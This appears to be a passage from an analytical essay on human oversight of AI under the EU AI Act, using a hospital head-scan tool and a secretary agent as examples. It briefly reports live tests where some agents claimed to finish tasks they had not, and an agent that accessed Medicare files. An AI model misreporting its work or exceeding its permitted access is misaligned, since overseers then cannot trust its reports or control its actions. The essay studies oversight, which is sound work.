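Their worked example of a tool for head scans describes the systemic layer. Senior radiologists, safety teams and system designers review the tool weekly or monthly, and after incidents. They look at how often the tool raises alerts, whether radiologists' corrections cluster, and what changed after a software update. They can restrict the tool to certain uses, suspend it or order retraining. The invented hospital's safety officer fits this description almost exactly. The engineer fits it less well, because she can retrain the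 tool but has no authority to suspend it.

The systemic layer is broad. In the head-scan example, its overseers also look for time that staff lose to technical problems, which may be a matter of efficiency rather than safety. If everyone who notices a problem and improves the system is an overseer, most of the hospital's IT department could qualify. The compliance layer is also unclear, because Gaube and colleagues define it as real-time monitoring but then describe periodic audits.

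The seminar's own report, *Challenges of Human Oversight* by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, is stricter in places. It describes oversight as something people typically do at runtime, while the system is in use. One working group concluded that training, design and organisational conditions are not themselves oversight, although oversight needs them to be effective. The legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg added that the AI Act's concept is narrower than many others, because it covers only oversight during use by someone who can intervene.

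### One retraining, two reasons

Suppose the engineer retrains the tool on 5,000 recent scans. She might do it because false alarms are slowing the radiologists down, or because the safety officer has found that the tool misses bleeds in elderly patients. The scans, the code and the resulting model are the same in both cases. Three tests might distinguish oversight from maintenance here: her aim, what she is changing, and whether she can stop the tool's use.

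Judged by its purpose, retraining to reduce false alarms is maintenance, while retraining to protect elderly patients is a response to a risk. This distinction removes much of the conflict between the sources, because Gaube and colleagues count retraining as an intervention when monitoring has revealed a risk, and Sterz and colleagues can exclude engineering work done for other reasons.

People often have both purposes, though, and can claim the more respectable one afterwards. It is easier to tell which one governs their work when the two conflict. Suppose the engineer tests both versions on 1,000 scans, 50 of which show a bleed:

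| | Missed bleeds | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current version | 4 | 90 | 90.6% |
| Retrained version | 6 | 30 | 96.4% |

An engineer responsible only for performance would release the retrained version, but one responsible for reducing risk would hold it back until she knew whether 60 fewer false alarms justified two more missed bleeds. The fewer false alarms might justify the missed bleeds if radiologists used the time saved to read difficult scans more carefully, but she would have to check. The hospital can therefore learn something about the engineer's role from which figures she must report before a release and who can refuse it.

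Purpose also explains why performance monitoring is harder to exclude from oversight in a hospital than elsewhere. A small loss of accuracy in a tool that looks for bleeding may kill a patient, whereas a film-recommendation service can become much less accurate without endangering anyone.

Asking what the engineer changes is less helpful. She changes a live process when she releases a retrained model, whatever her reason, because the hospital goes on reading scans when one version replaces another. Retraining can seem separate from live use only because it produces a future version. This test is better at excluding other work, such as training the first version before any hospital used it.

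The authority to stop use matters because retraining takes time. If retraining takes three weeks, an engineer who can do nothing else must let the tool go on missing bleeds until then, whereas someone who can suspend its use for elderly patients can protect them immediately. That authority alone doesn't make someone an overseer, since an IT manager may be able to switch off the server for an upgrade.

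| Test | Retraining to reduce false alarms | Retraining after missed bleeds |
|---|---|---|
| Is the purpose to reduce risk? | No | Yes |
| Does it change a live process? | Yes, on release | Yes, on release |
| Can the engineer stop use in the meantime? | No | No |

The second retraining is part of the oversight of the tool, but that doesn't make the engineer its overseer. The safety officer found the danger, asked for the change and can suspend the tool until the change is ready. The engineer carries out the intervention. She would become an overseer if the hospital also asked her to look for dangers to patients and gave her a way to have the tool stopped. She might then notice faults that the safety officer would miss.

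Purpose is the best of the three tests, and authority is a useful check on whether the hospital takes that purpose seriously. The hospital couldn't satisfy Article 14 of the AI Act with retraining alone or yearly audits alone. But maintenance can matter legally. Baum and colleagues point to separate duties that apply after a system reaches the market and help providers learn from its use.

### During, after and before

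Baum and Laux distinguish three ways of being on the loop, according to when a person exercises influence:

- **Synchronous:** the person watches in real time and can intervene immediately, as the shift supervisor does.
- **Asynchronous:** the person reviews the system periodically and changes how it will behave in future, as the safety officer does.
- **Anticipatory:** the person sets limits or other conditions before the system acts, as the department head did.

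Whether oversight is synchronous or asynchronous depends on whether the reviewer can act before a report takes effect, not on the length of the delay. If the hospital held routine reports until the evening so that a reviewer could withdraw any of them, her oversight would be synchronous. Reading a report one minute after it has gone out is asynchronous oversight.

Baum and Laux say that their account doesn't focus on audits after the event, yet they give weekly audits as an example of the asynchronous mode. Their account can include such audits because it uses two timescales. The provider's runtime lasts from the system's first deployment until its retirement, and within it the deployer repeatedly sets the system up, uses it and inspects the results. A weekly audit examines past decisions, but it can still change a running process.

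The safety officer meets this condition when she suspends the tool on Friday because of a bleed it missed on Tuesday. An inspector who examines a tool the hospital has already retired may learn a lot but has nothing left to correct. An outside auditor who can only write a report depends on someone else to act on it.

### How quickly a review can find a fault

Even a careful weekly review may take a long time to reveal a pattern. Suppose the hospital sees ten elderly patients with bleeds each week, the safety officer learns of every bleed the tool misses, and an update raises the share missed from 4% to 12%. She would find at least one missed bleed in about a third of weeks before the update and in about seven weeks out of ten after it. She therefore can't infer much from one missed bleed on a Friday about whether the tool has become worse.

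After ten weeks, she would expect 12 missed bleeds among 100 patients instead of four, a difference hard to attribute to chance. But by then the tool would have missed about eight more bleeds than it would have before the update. A provider that received the same figures from ten such hospitals could have as much evidence after one week.

The safety officer doesn't have to wait for statistical proof. She could examine each missed bleed and restrict the tool on suspicion, though she would sometimes restrict a tool that is working normally. She should also look at elderly patients separately. Gaube and colleagues warn that aggregated figures can hide clinically important errors, and the hospital's overall miss rate might barely change if most of its patients with bleeds are younger.

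A hospital that relies on systemic review should know roughly how many errors it will need to see before it acts.

### Limits set in advance, or ordinary design

Baum and Laux require three features together for a person's influence to count as oversight in the anticipatory mode. The influence must be directed at a live process during the provider's runtime, it must concern a particular deployment, and the person must be able to inspect the system's behaviour and revise the limits. They consider the third feature the most important, and if nobody can revisit a choice during the system's life, they call it design rather than oversight. Without these requirements, the anticipatory mode might seem to include everyone who built the tool, since every design choice affects what a system does later.

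Their example is a car that brakes automatically in an emergency, too quickly for anyone to intervene. A person who can adjust the braking's sensitivity, perhaps within legal limits, has anticipatory influence over it. A manufacturer that permanently fixed the sensitivity at the factory would have designed the braking but would not have this influence over it.

The department head chose the threshold for this hospital and can change it, so he has anticipatory influence over the tool. To oversee it as well, he would at least need to see the results.

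The hospital could arrange this fairly cheaply. Each month the safety officer could send him the missed bleeds and false alarms, broken down by patient group, and he would have to keep the threshold, change it or stop using the tool for some patients. He would then be overseeing the limits within which the tool handles all scans. This is a different job from overseeing individual scans, which he would still not be doing, and it relies on different evidence.

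### The secretary agent

Baum and colleagues develop the anticipatory mode for AI agents. They imagine a research-group leader whose agent handles dozens of items an hour, sorting her messages, drafting replies, and scheduling or declining meetings. If she approved every action, she would lose most of the agent's benefit, but if she only looked at overall patterns, she could miss what matters to her.

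Over one week the agent declines several meetings, each for a sensible reason, such as a taken slot or a minor topic. But many of these requests come from her students, who tend to ask at short notice. Although she might have accepted each refusal on its own, she would reject the pattern because she is responsible for supervising the students. Likewise, the agent might forward an unpublished manuscript to half a dozen people, each with a plausible reason to see it, until confidential work has circulated much too widely.

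Baum and colleagues propose that she write a "normative agenda", an explicit statement of the conditions under which the agent acts for her. It has four kinds of content:

- purposes, including which comes first when they conflict
- authorisation boundaries, such as which actions, data and people are off limits
- considerations for cases that the rules don't settle, such as her commitment to her students
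- escalation triggers, the conditions under which the agent must hand a case to a person

The agenda is supposed to contain reasons that can have exceptions, rather than a closed list of rules. For example, the agent may normally decline unsolicited requests from journalists, but not from one who is also a long-standing collaborator. She can't list every exception beforehand. A human assistant would learn many of them by working with her, and she could ask him whether he understood why something mattered. Baum and colleagues argue that she can't rely on this with an agent, so she has to make her reasons explicit and keep revising them.

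She does so in a repeated cycle:

1. **Specification:** she writes or revises the agenda, perhaps after testing a draft on simulated cases.
2. **Action:** the agent works within it.
3. **Inspection:** she examines what the agent did and uses what she learns in the next revision.

Inspection can reveal a commitment she had never written down, such as putting her students first. It can also reveal cases where the agenda didn't rank two considerations, and objections from people the agent has affected. She might inspect some actions at the end of each day and look for broader patterns every few months. Most of her work therefore resembles what Sheridan called planning, teaching and learning.

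For the cycle to work, the software must also let her express reasons and exceptions, keep records she can read, and apply her revisions reliably before the next inspection. She needs time as well. Baum and colleagues warn that the cycle will fail if an organisation expects an unsupported person to maintain it.

Existing agents may not be ready for this. Baum and colleagues cite Shapira and colleagues' live tests of AI agents, in which some agents reported completing tasks when they hadn't. If the research leader inspected only her agent's summaries every evening, she could miss such false reports. Baum and colleagues conclude that an organisation should postpone using a high-risk agent if it needs anticipatory oversight that its software can't support.

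### Who answers when it goes wrong

The account distinguishes four failures, which matter because they require different repairs:

| Failure | What goes wrong | Who has to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The agenda is incomplete or unsuitable | The person who wrote it |
| Translation | The software doesn't put the agenda into a form the agent can use | The provider |
| Compliance | The agent's behaviour doesn't follow the agenda | The provider |
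| Inspection | Nobody checks the agent's behaviour properly against the agenda | The person who should have checked, or the provider if the system makes checking impossible |

Harm can also occur when nobody has made a mistake. Suppose the agent exposes a confidential draft through an exchange that the research leader couldn't have foreseen. Baum and colleagues hold that she must still answer for it. They call this "strict moral answerability", an idea that builds on earlier work by one of them, the philosopher Maximilian Kiener. "Strict" has roughly its legal sense, in which someone can be responsible without intention, recklessness or negligence.

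If someone is answerable, the people affected may demand an explanation from her, but she isn't necessarily to blame. She might justify what happened by showing that the agenda was adequate, or excuse it by admitting that the agenda fell short and explaining why she couldn't reasonably have known. If she can do neither, she may deserve blame.

The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that a person is answerable for an act only if she had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against it. Nobody has that opportunity when the harm is unforeseeable. Kiener replies that she had an earlier opportunity, because she could have taken precautions against that type of harm even though she couldn't predict this instance. On Baum and colleagues' account, she has that earlier opportunity every time she revises the agenda.

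The reply is convincing for harms that her role requires her to guard against, such as leaks of confidential work. It also gives the injured collaborator somebody to ask. But it requires less than the definition of moral responsibility that Baum and Langer had earlier written with Sterz and colleagues, under which a person must have sufficient knowledge of the situation. The two are compatible only if a person can owe an explanation for something she was not morally responsible for under that definition. In practice, colleagues may forget the distinction, and someone who repeatedly has to explain unforeseeable harms could become what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

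Baum and colleagues reduce this danger by allowing several parties to be fully answerable for the same harm. Neither the provider nor the research leader can escape responsibility by pointing to the other. However, their analysis covers one person supervising one or more agents, and they say it needs further work before it applies to several people sharing the task or to an institution. A hospital can therefore use the cycle more easily than the account of responsibility.

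### The objection that nobody is watching

While the secretary agent works, the research leader may be teaching or asleep. If an overseer must be in a position to consciously monitor a system and intervene, it is unclear who oversees the agent during those hours. Baum and Laux themselves say that a person in the anticipatory mode is not monitoring during the deployer's runtime. Someone could reasonably conclude that the research leader has configured a machine and will check on it later, and that neither counts as overseeing what it is doing now.

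Baum and colleagues' account contains a reply to this objection, though they don't list it among those they answer. First, they present anticipatory oversight as an addition to live oversight, and the escalation triggers determine when a person must step in. Second, they treat specification and inspection as phases of the agent's runtime, so the overseer does monitor the agent, but over a series of actions rather than one at a time. They read Article 14's reference to detecting "unexpected performance" as meaning, for agents, detecting patterns of behaviour. Third, they argue that continuous monitoring would defeat the purpose of using an agent.

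The last point explains why she would rather not watch, but it doesn't show that she is overseeing. A hospital could just as well say that paying a night supervisor would defeat the purpose of buying an automatic queue.

The argument from inspection is much stronger. Nobody who watched the agent decline one meeting would have seen that it was neglecting students, but the leader can see this at Friday's inspection and correct it before the students have lost much. However, if the agent sends a confidential manuscript to a journalist on Monday, Friday's inspection may come after publication.

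The triggers could prevent that only if somebody anticipated the danger and the software recognised it. Langer and colleagues describe a similar arrangement for self-driving vehicles, in which a remote overseer does other work until a vehicle refers a critical situation to her. They note that it is hard to understand a distant situation after such an interruption. She also gets no call if the software fails to detect a problem.

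The objection therefore holds only for some risks. The research leader oversees harms that build up slowly enough for her inspections to catch, and harms that a trigger reliably alerts her to in time. For a sudden, irreversible harm that no trigger catches, she relies on a limit she set in advance, which Manheim and Homewood would call control. That limit may protect people better than a tired overseer would, particularly if the software makes the forbidden action impossible, but she shouldn't claim that a person oversaw the action.

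### The Medicare files

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained access to files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The access became known in August.

With adequate records, investigators reviewing the case in August could still establish which files the agent opened and how it reached them. They could close that route, look for other cases and warn the people concerned. They could also check whether anyone had put such files off limits. If nobody had, the failure was in the specification, and a clearer boundary would help. If the agent crossed an existing boundary, writing it more clearly might achieve nothing, because the software had failed to enforce it.

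A review in August could not have prevented the access in June. More frequent reviews would have given the agent less time to repeat it, but even a daily review would have come after the agent accessed the first file. Only a working barrier, or a person who was alerted in time and could stop the agent, could have protected that file. Deleting any copies might limit further harm, but anyone who had read the file would still know its contents.

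The people whose records were in those files can reasonably demand an explanation, even if nobody could have foreseen how the agent would get in. An organisation that sets limits on an agent and inspects its work only every two months would have to explain why it thought that was often enough for medical records.

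## How to tell whether an oversight role meets its requirements

Suppose an auditor visits the hospital to find out whether its shift supervisor can oversee the queue. The hospital shows the auditor her job description, her training certificate and the stop button. All of these could be in order even if she has never recognised a dangerous change in the queue.

### What organisations tend to assume

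The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), guidance from the European Data Protection Supervisor, describes twelve common assumptions that can make oversight fail:

- **About the technology:** the system will stay within the conditions its designers expected, and it will hand unusual cases to a person.
- **About people working with it:** automation doesn't affect their judgment, supervision means that a decision isn't automated, they have the authority to decide, they have the means to override, explanations help them oversee, people and machines work better together, and oversight can make up for a system's defects.
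- **About the overseers:** they know what to do, they are able to do it, and they intend to reduce risks.

Several of the guidance's cases involve overseers whose powers were mostly nominal. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories of support. Advisers could formally override the result, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear rules on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent debt notices to welfare recipients, staff in theory had the power and understanding to stop a wrong notice, but many processed notices without proper review, partly because their targets rewarded volume.

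The EDPS chose these cases to illustrate failures, so they don't establish how often oversight fails. They do suggest that an auditor should look beyond the job description, which would have revealed neither the Polish managers' instructions nor the Australian targets.

### What an assessor could check

For each element of the supervisor's role, the auditor can look at a record and then ask for something harder to produce.

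| Element | What a record can show | What the auditor could also ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Dates and content of training | Her response to real past failures of the tool |
| Access to information | A list of the data on her screen | The time between a wrong change and its appearance on the screen |
| Attention | Shift length, breaks, number of cases | Her response to an unannounced test at three in the morning |
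| Authority and means | Written permission and a stop button | A drill in which she stops the tool, and what happened after earlier overrides |

The EDPS recommends that training include examples of the system's failures, and cites research in which direct exposure to failures reduced automation bias. It also wants overseers to know whether missed problems or false alarms matter more in their job. A training certificate doesn't show that an overseer has practiced with the tool, because the training may have been only a presentation.

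If the supervisor misses a dangerous change, the auditor needs to know why. Gaube and colleagues ask separately whether the right information is available in time, whether the overseer can detect it, and whether she interprets it correctly. A faster data feed might make the information available in time, but it wouldn't help a supervisor who sees the change and thinks it is harmless.

Workload is easier to check. If the auditor watches several radiologists read scans carefully and finds that they need six minutes per scan, an eight-hour shift has room for 80 reports. A hospital that expects 200 can't also claim that its radiologist examines every one.

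Records of how often people agree with a tool are hard to interpret on their own. According to the EDPS, an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish tool that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. An auditor can't tell from that figure whether the officers were careless, and needs cases in which the tool was wrong. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) cites a trial that used such cases, in which 40 clinicians looked for a torn knee ligament on scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance.

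### Checklists and trials

Langer and colleagues describe a range of possible tests, from simple checklists to experiments with overseers. A checklist might ask whether the overseer has had adequate training, whether someone has warned her of her tendency to overtrust the system, and whether she has a stop button. An auditor can check these items in an afternoon and compare the answers with those of other hospitals.

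But a role can pass a checklist without providing effective oversight. The hospital could truthfully tick every item for a supervisor who recognises none of the tool's mistakes. Adding items would help only up to a point. Langer and colleagues note that an auditor could keep adding requirements indefinitely, such as particular skills or a maximum length for each monitoring period.

Existing proposals tend to rely on checklists. Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, translate the Act's requirements into practical checks. They distinguish controls, which examine processes and safeguards, from tests, which measure what happens under specified conditions. All seven of their checks for human agency and oversight are controls, such as confirming that an operator can take over. Three of the seven concern users' consent and preferences,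 which have little to do with watching for danger. Five of their seven checks for technical robustness are tests. Buscemi and colleagues don't claim that their list is exhaustive, but an organisation that followed it would test its software much more thoroughly than its overseers.

In a trial, overseers would monitor the system for a set period while researchers measure whether they notice faulty outputs, intervene when necessary and override correctly. Green wants this kind of evidence before a government uses an algorithm at all. Trials are expensive, however, and Langer and colleagues expect organisations to need specialists in psychology or human-computer interaction, and often several studies. A result from one hospital may not hold in another, and nobody has settled whether to repeat the trial after each software update or change of staff.

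Small companies may be unable to afford this. But Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and an organisation could defend its choice afterwards as the best possible one. They suggest adding a trial when a checklist gives an unclear result.

A checklist is more reliable for showing that an oversight role fails its requirements than for showing that it meets them. If the stop button doesn't work, the auditor can conclude without a trial that the supervisor can't use it. But even when the role passes every item, the auditor doesn't know whether the supervisor catches the tool's mistakes, so a high-stakes role should also require a trial.

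### Counting seeded faults

One practical trial is to plant known errors, or seeded faults, in a person's work. Suppose the hospital mixes 14 faulty drafts with the radiologist's ordinary ones and she catches them all. If her true detection rate is *p*, and each fault is an independent test, her chance of catching all *n* faults is:

chance of a perfect result = *p*ⁿ

If she caught only 80% of such faults in the long run, the probability of her finding 14 out of 14 would be 0.8¹⁴, or 4.4%. Because this is below 5%, the result supports a detection rate of at least 80% at 95% confidence. Finding 13 out of 13 would not be enough, because 0.8¹³ is 5.5%. To support a rate of at least 95%, she would have to find 59 out of 59, because 0.95⁵⁹ is 4.8%.

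| Detection rate to support | If she misses none | If she misses one |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14 of 14 | 21 of 22 |
| 90% | 29 of 29 | 45 of 46 |
| 95% | 59 of 59 | 92 of 93 |

Passing such a test is much stronger evidence than failing it. A radiologist who catches 95% of faults has only a 49% chance of finding 14 out of 14, so a hospital that dismissed everyone who missed one would lose about half of the radiologists this good. If it planted 22 faults and allowed one miss, about 70% of them would pass. The hospital has to choose the number of faults and allowed misses beforehand, because extending the test after a miss gives a weak overseer extra chances to pass.

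The auditor must also count how many correct drafts the reviewer rejects. If 2% of drafts are faulty, as in ordinary work, a test with 59 faults requires 2,950 drafts, which take almost 15 days to review at 200 a day. A higher share of faults would shorten the test, but it could overstate how well she catches faults in ordinary work, because she would learn to expect them and people tend to be worse at noticing failures when failures are rare.

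The EDPS describes Threat Image Projection, an airport security method in which software inserts fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable intervals and immediately tells the screener whether they spotted them. The screener gets practice during ordinary shifts, and the employer learns how attentive screeners are at different hours. A hospital could do the same with draft reports, as long as its software withdrew every planted draft before it could affect a patient.

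### Planted faults and real ones

Testers plant only the faults they can think of. If the hospital's engineer takes scans with obvious bleeds and writes "no bleeding" in the drafts, the radiologist will probably catch them all. But the tool's real mistakes may be on faint bleeds that she also finds hard to see. Catching 14 out of 14 planted faults supports a claim only about faults like those 14. The hospital would need at least 42 faults, 14 of each kind, to support the same 80% rate separately for missed bleeds, false alarms and reports attached to the wrong patient.

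Using the tool's own past errors would be more realistic, but the hospital knows only about the errors somebody discovered. A planted error should also come with whatever explanation the tool would give, because it may be easier to reject without one. The EDPS cites an experiment with 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants, in which wrong recommendations with simple, easily understood explanations significantly reduced the clinicians' accuracy.

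Individual faults also can't test whether someone notices a pattern. To test that, the hospital would have to simulate a faulty update and count how many cases pass before the safety officer restricts the tool's use.

Fairness is a deeper problem because the testers may disagree about which outputs are wrong. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for a job, and 50 in the first group and 20 in the second are qualified. A tool that invites exactly the qualified applicants treats qualified people in both groups alike, but invites 50% of the first group and 20% of the second. An overseer who objects to this gap is right if fairness means equal invitation rates, but wrong if it means equal chances for qualified applicants. Langer and colleagues note that the various definitions of fairness can't all be satisfied at once, so there is no agreed set of correct answers to test the overseer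 against.

An auditor can still plant cases that almost everyone would call unfair, such as two identical applications with different names and very different scores. Catching those is only weak evidence that an overseer would catch subtler discrimination. The overseer's incentives also need to be realistic, because someone who recognises discrimination in a laboratory might not act on it at work. The EDPS reports a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in which 1,400 professionals worked on hiring or lending decisions. They were no more likely to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones, and tended to put the company's interests before fairness.

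### What the Dagstuhl template revealed

Gaube and colleagues offer a template that an organisation can use to examine its oversight before paying for a trial. The organisation first describes the task, the AI system, its users and the rules they work under. It then describes the purpose of the oversight, the technology and people involved, and how it is organised. Finally, it sets out how overseers monitor, assess risks, decide and intervene, separately for real-time, systemic and compliance oversight where relevant.

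The template was tried on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, software transcribes recorded job interviews and scores each applicant's fit from 0 to 100%. Poor sound makes the transcripts less accurate, particularly for applicants whose first language isn't English, which can lower their scores. A hiring manager gets warnings about sound quality and transcription errors and can ignore the score. A technician watches results across groups, and compliance officers assess reports of unfairness.

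The template exposed a possible diffusion of responsibility in this system. For example, the manager might assume that the technician would notice low scores for non-native speakers, while the technician waited for the manager to report a bad transcript. Gaube and colleagues concluded that the organisation needed clearer roles and accountability.

An auditor could also question two parts of the completed form. It leaves the decision to intervene to each overseer's training, duties and discretion, so it doesn't specify how many transcription errors make a score unusable. It also makes the manager responsible for hiring quickly, although it lists limited time as a reason why problems may go undetected. Filling in the template can reveal such conflicts with little effort, but only a trial could show whether the manager notices a bad transcript.

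### What the law and the standards require

Article 26 of the AI Act requires the hospital to appoint capable overseers, monitor the tool and suspend its use if it seems dangerous. Neither that Article nor Article 14, which covers the tool's design, sets a detection rate or specifies a trial.

These duties don't apply yet. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* explains that the regulation postponed the high-risk duties for uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The duties for products already subject to EU safety law (Annex I), such as medical devices, apply from 2 August 2028.

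The paper argues that until late 2027, whether the human fallback is real will be "settled, if at all, by contract". This is slightly too strong, because Article 22 of the GDPR already restricts solely automated decisions. But a hospital that wants evidence now could make a seeded-fault trial a condition of buying the tool.

The AI Act's duty concerning automation bias will be difficult to enforce. Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation bias in the AI Act* (2025) criticises the Act's focus on providers because design and context also cause the bias. A manufacturer can warn radiologists against trusting the tool too much, but the hospital decides how many reports they must sign.

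Technical standards are supposed to make the requirements more concrete. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 13* (2026) explains that organisations may use harmonised European standards to demonstrate compliance with the Act. The one on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, is still a draft. The German standards body DIN, on its page for the draft, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), gives the draft's publication date as 7 August 2026 and the comment deadline as 7 October.

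The draft's table of contents, also published by DIN, has one clause on awareness of automation bias and another on testing for it, which suggests that a warning alone won't be enough. Other clauses cover reaction times, overload and the means to override or stop a system. The draft lists retrospective review as a category of oversight measure, alongside continuous monitoring and intervention after an alert. This is a reason to count the safety officer's weekly review as oversight, at least if the category stays in the final version.

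The standard may help the hospital less than it helps the manufacturer. According to BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the British standards body's page for the same draft, the standard is intended mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service.

An international standard, ISO/IEC 42105, will offer guidance on human oversight. DIN's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025) lists it as a draft international standard open for comment until 16 February 2026.

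### How much risk reduction is enough

A detection rate is useful only if the hospital knows what rate it needs. Baum and Laux ask for a substantial reduction in risk, whereas Gaube and colleagues ask for a sufficient one. An overseer can reduce risk substantially without reducing it enough.

Suppose the tool drafts 10,000 reports a year, of which 200 are seriously wrong. A radiologist who catches 80% of the errors stops 160 of them and lets 40 through. If the hospital's radiologists made 30 serious errors in 10,000 reports before it bought the tool, more serious errors now reach its patients. She would have to catch 85% to restore the earlier level of safety. Catching all of 19 seeded faults would support that rate.

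The earlier level isn't necessarily the right target. The hospital might accept ten more errors if faster reports save more patients than the errors harm, or it might demand fewer than before because a missed bleed can kill. The hospital should set its threshold before the trial, preferably with people who have no stake in the tool. Otherwise it may settle on whatever rate its radiologists achieve.

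The standard for success also varies. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly demanding forms of effective oversight: taking over when the system fails, detecting its errors, and synergy, in which the person corrects errors but relies on the system when it is right. With synergy, the person and the system together do better than either would alone. A supervisor who can run the queue by hand during a power cut has shown only the first form.

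### When nobody can pass

If the radiologist fails, the hospital should find out whether anyone could have passed in her position. If she does well with 80 reports a day and badly with 200, the workload is the problem. If several good radiologists fail even with plenty of time, people may be unable to see the faults, in which case more training or a stricter supervisor won't help.

The hospital could then have radiologists work without the tool's drafts on the kinds of scan where they miss the drafts' errors, or it could add an independent check that doesn't share the tool's weaknesses. Each option has drawbacks, and reading scans unaided is safer only if radiologists make fewer errors that way.

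Some systems, such as a car's automatic emergency brake, act too fast for anyone to intervene but may still be safer than a person. The draft European standard has a clause on cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible, so its drafters evidently expect such systems. Gaube and colleagues leave open what designers and regulators should do when meaningful oversight isn't achievable. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use, which makes it hard for the provider to rely on technical safeguards alone. The provider could argue that regular review and the power to withdraw the system are proportionate, but that argument is weaker if a single failure can kill someone before the next review.

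The EDPS rejects using human oversight as a safety net to justify a defective system. If nobody can catch the tool's errors on faint bleeds, the radiologist's signature gives patients with those bleeds no extra protection. A hospital that keeps using the tool for their scans has to show that it is accurate enough without her review.
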